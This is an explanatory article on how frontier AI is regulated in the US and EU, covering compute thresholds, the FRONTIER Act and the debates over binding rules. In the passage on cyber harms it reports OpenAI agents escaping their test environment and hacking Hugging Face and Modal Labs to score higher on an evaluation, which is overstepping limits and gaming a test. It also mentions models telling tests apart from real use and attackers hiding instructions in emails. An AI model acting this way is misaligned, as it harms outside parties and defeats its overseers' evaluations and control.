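# Regulating frontier AI: the roles of government, companies and nonprofits, and how rules can be enforced

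## Frontier AI and the bodies that might govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write text and software, read images and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies build them. Regulation of frontier AI covers the duties that governments impose or propose to impose on those companies, and the checks that the companies, private auditors and nonprofits carry out, whether or not the law requires them. As of early December 2026, the European Union and several US states have binding rules for frontier developers, but the US Congress has passed none.

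Definitions of frontier AI differ. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They wrote "could" because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a model can do. They acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

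Legislators want a threshold that a company can calculate in advance, and they usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House, would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A chip in an AI data centre performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second, and at that speed one chip would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand chips would take about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because training runs never use their chips fully.

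### How a company makes and releases a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. Nobody writes its behaviour by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, a developer first collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, usually predicting the next word or part of a word when the data is text, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to reduce the errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar specialised chips.

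A model's weights are the strengths of the connections in its neural network. They are stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. This is why security specialists worry about the theft of weights, and why a company that publishes its weights gives away far more than a description of its product.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad abilities but does not yet behave as its developers want. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples and reward the outputs they want, testing it between rounds until it meets their specification. Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, for example by measuring how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure. Results before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common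 for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

The developer then builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to the model GPT-5. Post-training puts some safeguards into the weights, while others, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, are part of the surrounding software. Someone who runs the weights on separate hardware can leave the filter out.

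Release can mean several things. A developer may keep a model for its own staff (internal use). It may sell access through an app or a programming interface (API) while keeping the weights on its servers, so it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Small companies and researchers gain a lot from open weights, but the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

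### Why so few companies can do it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI in which the hardware and energy cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $1.2 billion two years later. The final run is only part of the expense, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs requires three to five billion dollars of capital and roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

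Developers can get near the frontier more cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy from. But it lets abilities spread to developers who spend too little to attract legislators' notice, which is a problem for any rule that identifies its targets by cost or compute.

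Still, a regulator of frontier AI would oversee a small number of companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Six firms, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker, have signed the Trump administration's voluntary safety accord. On a broader count, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are written plans for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk.

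### Four jobs

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation would need standards, a way for regulators to see how AI is developed, and a way to secure compliance, which might extend to sanctions and licences. To keep track of who does what, it helps to divide the work slightly differently, into setting a rule, checking compliance, judging how dangerous a model is, and imposing a sanction.

It is easy to confuse checking compliance with judging danger. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will put 200 questions about pathogens to every new model before release. An auditor who can read the test logs can establish whether staff asked them. Whether the questions would reveal a model that could help someone start an epidemic is a scientific question that the auditor can't answer from the logs, so a developer could be found fully compliant with a framework that is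 inadequate.

For cars, one US agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, does most of this work. It crash-tests cars, publishes the results, sets national standards and can order recalls. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) makes the comparison with AI, where these jobs are split among many bodies and, at the US federal level, depend largely on promises.

### The cast

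Legislatures set binding rules and the penalties for breaking them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. In Congress, Democrats take control of both chambers in January after the November midterms. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

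Regulators apply the laws that legislatures pass by demanding documents, investigating, and seeking or imposing fines. California's attorney general has this role under the state's frontier AI law, and the European Commission's AI Office has it under the EU AI Act. No US federal agency yet enforces a law written for frontier models.

Government testing institutes employ technical staff who test models and report what they find, but the institutes usually have no power to issue orders. Britain has the AI Security Institute. Its US counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in line with a September executive order that tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar's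 *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. The US centre has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. ABC News found in November that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

A chemistry test from October is an example of what such an institute can contribute. Scale AI worked with CAISSI to assemble 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and ran about 30 frontier models on them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models that flagged a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. This evidence is useful for judging danger, but a poor score carries no penalty.

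Developers do more of the four jobs than anyone else. They write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide when to release. They also propose laws. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of legislation that would let the government block models it deemed unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) collected replies from critics who thought the proposal far too weak.

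Industry bodies speak for companies collectively. At a Washington conference on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for one consistent national standard. Schruers shared the panel with Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who wants states to keep much of their authority, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). They all agreed that AI needs more oversight.

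Private auditors and nonprofit evaluators are outsiders who examine a developer's work with the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean rigorous third-party checks of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information, and they want both for-profit and nonprofit auditors to do it. Their affiliations are a fair guide to the field, and include METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do), Apollo Research, Transluce, SaferAI and UL Solutions (a commercial product-testing firm). Some of these organisations would presumably gain work if the proposal succeeded. The case for access doesn't depend on who makes it, because an outsider with only the public product cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

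Watchdogs work mostly from outside, through public documents, campaigns and sometimes lawsuits. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Tech Oversight Project has urged the incoming Democratic majority to call technology executives to hearings.

### One model, from training to release

Imagine a large developer in California that plans a model well above 10^26 operations, bigger than anything it has trained before.

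The company decides for itself whether to begin the training run, and no US official has to approve it. At this stage, state law mainly requires documentation. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, according to a survey of US rules by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Amodei's outline would require a risk assessment before training. Anderljung and colleagues went further in 2023, when they raised the possibility of licensing development itself.

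Once a model is trained, the company's own staff do most of the testing. The company may also invite METR or another evaluator, typically under a private contract, but Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. CAISSI may test the model too. It has a role in the administration's framework for testing before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, but companies take part voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework's text in August without publishing it. None of these testers can stop the company from going ahead with a model they conclude is dangerous.

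Meanwhile the company's engineers have probably begun to use the model themselves. Outsiders know least about this stage, and harm can occur before launch. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began during an internal OpenAI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason. A state may learn of an incident at this stage if its law requires a report, but only after the incident has happened.

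Whether a company releases a model with closed or open weights determines how much control anyone has over it later. If the company keeps the weights, a regulator with the right powers could order it to restrict the model or switch it off. Once the company publishes them, a regulator can still punish the company, but copies of the model stay in circulation.

More bodies have a role after release. The company must report critical safety incidents to California, and the state's attorney general can go to court over violations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems in an emergency, but it is still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So the outsiders best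 placed to judge this company's model before release cannot block it, and the officials who can seek a penalty mostly act after it is released.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- **July 2023:** Leading AI companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on the safe, secure and transparent development of their models.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
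- **August 2025:** The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signed an executive order that, as Broadband Breakfast recounts, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **January 2026:** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect.
- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House.
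- **29 September 2026:** Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on what Trump called "self-policing".
- **3 December 2026:** Administration officials met the signatories, who agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

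## The argument for binding rules and the objections to it

The case for binding rules on frontier developers depends on four claims:

1. Frontier models can gravely harm people who neither build nor use them.
2. Developers do not bear the full cost of that harm, and they are racing each other.
3. Existing law and voluntary practice will not close the gap.
4. Governments can write and enforce rules that do more good than harm.

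Someone can accept that the danger is real and that nobody is dealing with it, and still oppose regulation because they think governments would do it badly. The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on how much the rule would burden companies. Even a modest risk may justify requiring companies to report break-ins, because reporting takes little effort, but letting an official block a product would need much stronger evidence.

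### The argument in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues made an early version of this argument in July 2023. They conceded that the models then in use did not appear capable of severely threatening public safety, so their argument was about future models. They thought three problems would make such models hard to regulate.

The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Nobody can test for every ability, and a model can gain new ones after release, when users train it further, connect it to a search engine or find better ways of prompting it.

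The *deployment safety problem* is that safeguards don't always work. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. Stricter filters only partly solve the problem because the same request may be innocent from one person and harmful from another.

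The *proliferation problem* is that a model costs far more to train than to run or copy. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. The following month a Stanford team spent less than $600 trying to build an imitation of ChatGPT from LLaMA.

These problems make each other worse. If a developer misses a dangerous ability and the weights then leak, criminals and hostile governments can use it, and no regulator can reach them. Anderljung and colleagues therefore thought that rules for particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss part of the danger, and that regulation should begin while a company is still developing the model.

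### How much harm frontier models can do

Biological weapons have been a standard example of grave harm since then, and the best public evidence on them is fairly reassuring. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

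The main outcome was whether a participant could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did all three, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

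This is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 could not turn a novice into a virologist, but weaker evidence about anything else. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it, so a doubling can't be ruled out. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, again with a wide range that includes no effect. They did not test how much AI would help a trained biologist, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

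Hacking needs no laboratory, and the 2026 evidence on it points the other way. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their locked test environment and breached Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. They also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

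One objection to binding rules is that software has found security flaws faster than people for years without a disaster. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point to fuzzers, which look for flaws by bombarding a program with random inputs. Fuzzers have long been free to download, and defenders have benefited greatly from them, so a tool that finds flaws does not necessarily favor attackers. But a fuzzer does not pick a target, use stolen passwords and break in. OpenAI's agents have done so since Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the paper.

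Frontier models have already harmed outsiders, but catastrophic harm is still a forecast. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei has warned that misaligned agents (ones pursuing aims their developers did not intend) could do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage within six to twelve months. He knows the models well, but this is one executive's judgement and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

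### Who pays, and why companies race

Even a careful company might take too much risk. Suppose three months of extra testing would cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by two percentage points, which makes the testing worth $2 billion to society. The company would go bankrupt before paying more than a fifth of the damage, so the testing is worth only $400 million to the company. If the delay would cost it $1 billion in sales, it will skip the testing.

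Most of the $1 billion that the delay would cost is business that rivals would take. If every company had to wait three months, the loss might fall to $200 million, and the benefit to the company alone would justify the testing. But any company that went ahead while the others waited would take their customers, so a promise to wait is hard to keep. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains why companies might ask a government for binding rules.

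Amodei's answer to the race has been what he calls a race to the top, in which a company shows that safe practices also win business and its rivals copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that this happens but thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Recruitment pressure probably does spread precautions that are easy to adopt, but it seems much less likely to spread one that would make a company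 lose its lead.

Amodei now wants more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly.

A harder objection is that a US rule does not bind Chinese developers, so American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead if only the US slowed down. The risk depends on how long compliance takes. Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. If so, a year's pause would eliminate the lead, while a few weeks of testing would only shorten it.

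### Why not rely on lawsuits and promises

Tort law, which lets people sue for harm, already gives companies some reason to be careful. If a company's employee injures someone in the course of work, the company is normally liable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that this rule does not apply when an AI agent does the same damage, and that current law probably can't deal with agents that a company never sold, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. It suggests that Congress clarify the law so that companies pay for the damage their agents do.

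Liability would help, because if victims could recover the whole loss, the testing in the example would be worth the full $2 billion to the company. But a court can't collect $100 billion from a company worth $20 billion, and victims receive damages only after the accident. Liability works best for harms that companies can afford to pay for, and the harms that legislators worry about most are too large for that.

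Companies can at least make promises to each other quickly. In September the lead sponsors of three state frontier AI laws wrote, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. This is a real challenge to the idea that legislation is necessary, because the sponsors had just passed laws themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused some of their training this year.

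Companies can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive, though, and some useful promises may be illegal. Amodei acknowledged in September that certain kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because an agreement among competitors to slow their products can look like a cartel. Voluntary agreements therefore still need government, either to permit them or to enforce them.

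### Whether government would do more good than harm

**Timing.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes two old objections to regulation seriously. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. The other, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says these objections are why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 and waited until the risks were clearer before asking for mandatory tests.

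Waiting for evidence is sensible, but rules written later can still go out of date. If Congress wrote a detailed test into law for the hacking methods of 2026, the test might be out of date before any company took it. Congress could instead name the risks and let an agency revise the tests, but giving the agency more discretion creates another difficulty.

**Advantage to incumbents.** Binding rules can favour large companies because some compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. A $5 million compliance programme would cost 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion. Some legislation therefore applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them, and suggests looking at what happens to companies in practice rather than at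 the text of the bill. The burden on smaller companies is a good reason to draw the exemption carefully, but a weak reason to exempt the largest developers, which critics sometimes accuse of wanting regulation to keep rivals out.

**Open models.** Exempting open-weight models from a rule leaves a large gap in its coverage, but restricting them takes cheap tools away from researchers and small companies. Anderljung and colleagues called open release an important public good but thought developers might need to hold back the most dangerous models, as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier rules should not become open-weights policy in disguise. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open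 models.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this middle position will not last. If open models are only months behind closed ones, a government that wants to keep a capability from criminals must restrict open weights, and then paid access to closed models as well. Nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and AI has nothing comparable. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relented, and online banking now depends on encryption.

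They would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, whatever its source. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own security flaws. The two had already argued for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse.

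The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both sides. The victim's defences worked, as an advocate of resilience would hope, but a small hospital's might have failed, and only OpenAI could have stopped the attack at its source. Resilience is also slow to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has a poor record at it. Even a few months' delay in the spread of a capability could be valuable if defenders used the time. Kapoor and Narayanan favour transparency and auditing, and regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention, so their objection applies mainly to licences and bans.

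**Abuse of executive power.** Officials with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it against companies that have displeased the president. Nolan reported in July that the administration had already spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

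The Cato Institute would require the government to prove its case to a judge before any shutdown, with an expedited hearing in an emergency. It also wants a clear threshold for action. A draft bill from Anthropic sets one at a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Cato acknowledges that free speech protections would slow the response to a real emergency.

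However, the lack of a frontier AI statute did not stop the administration from restricting these models. A law that set criteria for restrictions and allowed judicial review could leave companies better protected than they are now, provided that it also limited existing executive powers. But if Congress simply added a shutdown power to the export controls, Cato's fear would be justified.

### What the companies, their staff and the White House want

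OpenAI and Anthropic both want mandatory federal rules but disagree about how much power the government should have. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a national framework based on the state laws, with the Commerce Department's testing centre as the main federal safety body. The centre would evaluate models but could not block a release, as the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. In September, OpenAI's Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including some the company had previously declined to support.

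Anthropic wants AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. The company's June proposal would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. In September Amodei added a plan for pacing development, starting with outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not ask companies to stop training. He presents the principles in his November outline as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state law, according to thezvi.

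More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down rather than a pause.

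President Trump has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements, although his officials imposed restrictions over the summer. *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (Simple News Channel, 2026) reports that his June executive order created voluntary evaluations for cybersecurity risk under the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI wanted mandatory ones under civilian control. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump also rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Because Trump could veto any bill from the new Congress, the Cato Institute expects that only a narrow one could become law.

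## Which developers and models a rule covers

A frontier AI law has to describe its targets precisely enough for a company to tell whether it must comply. Legislators can base coverage on training compute, what a model can do, the size of the company, or how people use the model. Most of the American texts combine compute or its cost with company size.

### Why legislators count operations and dollars

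Capability would be the most direct criterion, since a model is dangerous because of what it can do, but it is also the hardest to write into law. A company doesn't know what its model can do until it has trained it, and a company that runs the tests itself partly decides whether the law applies to it. The tests can also be slow and inconclusive, like the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. A legislature could hardly require such a trial for every new model just to establish who is covered.

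Use-based rules apply to settings such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and they usually bind the business that uses the model there. Doug Fiefia's failed Utah bill, HB 286, included a rule of this kind alongside its frontier provisions. It would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Use-based rules work well for harms that depend on the audience, but they do little about a model that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use.

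Compute and company size say less about danger, but a company can work out both from its own records.

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heaviest duties | More than 10^25 operations | None |
| State frontier laws, heaviest duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
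| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu's bill) | More than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year |

The European threshold is less rigid than the American ones. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model poses once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so a model's capability still matters.

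### Working out a model's compute

For the neural networks behind chatbots, a standard approximation is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words that it processes. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

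Suppose a company trains a model with 300 billion parameters (3 × 10^11) on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10^13). Training takes 6 × 3 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations. This is nine times the European threshold but 10% below the American one.

The company then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, so the model now qualifies as a frontier model. A company that added the extra training late, after disappointing test results, could cross the threshold without planning to.

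The bill does not specify whether a developer must count the computing it used to generate artificial training data, which can be substantial. It is also unclear how the bill applies when a startup downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with another 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but the startup did less than a fifth of the computing. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The startup used 22%, so it would not normally count as the provider.

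### Which companies face the heavier duties

A compute threshold already excludes most small companies. A chip capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed, would need about 69 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. If chips rent for $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million.

The size tests separate the remaining companies. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill sets a much lower revenue threshold for its "large" tier but adds a test for AI spending. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that tying coverage to large research investments leaves smaller innovators free to build technology instead of dealing with red tape.

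Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a frontier company is doing, because AI companies can spend billions before they sell much. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI falls well short of the states' $500 million revenue threshold. But over 36 months it earns $300 million and spends $6 billion, which makes it a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor, though only very large developers need a licensed verification organization.

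Because the bill still requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $15 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if its staff used an extremely capable model every day. Congress could close this gap by letting spending alone qualify a company for a higher tier.

Both tests include a developer's affiliates, presumably so that a rich parent company can't avoid the rules by training its models through a small subsidiary. But the bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. That is probably a drafting mistake, but a company could try to use it to avoid the rules.

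### Regulating the model or the company

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the most suitable first filter available because it correlates with capability, companies can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can verify it. They thought that crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and that closer testing should inform what happens next, so compute alone would not determine which precautions a company must take.

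In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the large companies that build frontier models than the models themselves. They suggest a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. One of their reasons is that techniques change. "Reasoning" models, for example, get better answers by doing more computation each time someone asks a question, which doesn't count towards a threshold based on training computation. They also think much of the danger depends on how a company operates as a whole, including how well it protects its secrets and what it does with unreleased models.

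Rules based on models and rules based on companies would cover nearly the same developers today, so the dispute is mainly about unusual cases. A company that spends $10 billion a year could escape a model threshold of 10^26 training operations by keeping every model at 9 × 10^25. A rule based only on company spending would miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

The FRONTIER Act combines a model test with a company-size test. A company is covered only if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties then depend on its size. Because the model test comes first, the $10 billion company in the example would have no duties under the bill. The bill therefore reflects Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about company-wide risks in how strictly it treats frontier developers, but not in how it defines them.

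### A threshold that can only rise

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. In a technical report of December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its V3 model, which used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models of the time.

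Distillation makes the problem worse, because the FRONTIER Act has no explicit rule for adding the teacher model's compute to the student's total.

If legislators want early warning of new dangers, a high compute threshold can work for a long time, because the largest training runs usually reach new abilities first and also benefit from efficiency gains. But to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. For example, if an ability takes 10^26 operations today and that number halves every year, in three years a model could have the same ability with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, far below an unchanged American threshold.

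Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the official would have to consider advances in both algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^26 operations, which is a reason to raise that threshold, while better algorithms let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it. Only Congress could lower it, by passing another law.

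The upward-only rule for compute looks like a mistake, given how quickly training methods improve. It gives companies some assurance that an official won't suddenly extend the law to hundreds of startups. But Congress could have protected them by keeping the size tests fixed and letting officials raise or lower the compute threshold, as the European Commission can with its own.

### What counts as catastrophic

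The thresholds identify the developers, and the definition of catastrophic risk limits the dangers they must address. Under the FRONTIER Act, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

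- give help that is not publicly available in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It also excludes information that anyone could get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a chatbot that repeats a textbook does not create a catastrophic risk. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

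These limits exclude much of what worries people about AI, such as discrimination or the effect of chatbots on lonely teenagers. The bill leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI and to protect minors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The EU's notion of systemic risk is broader and includes serious effects on public health and fundamental rights.

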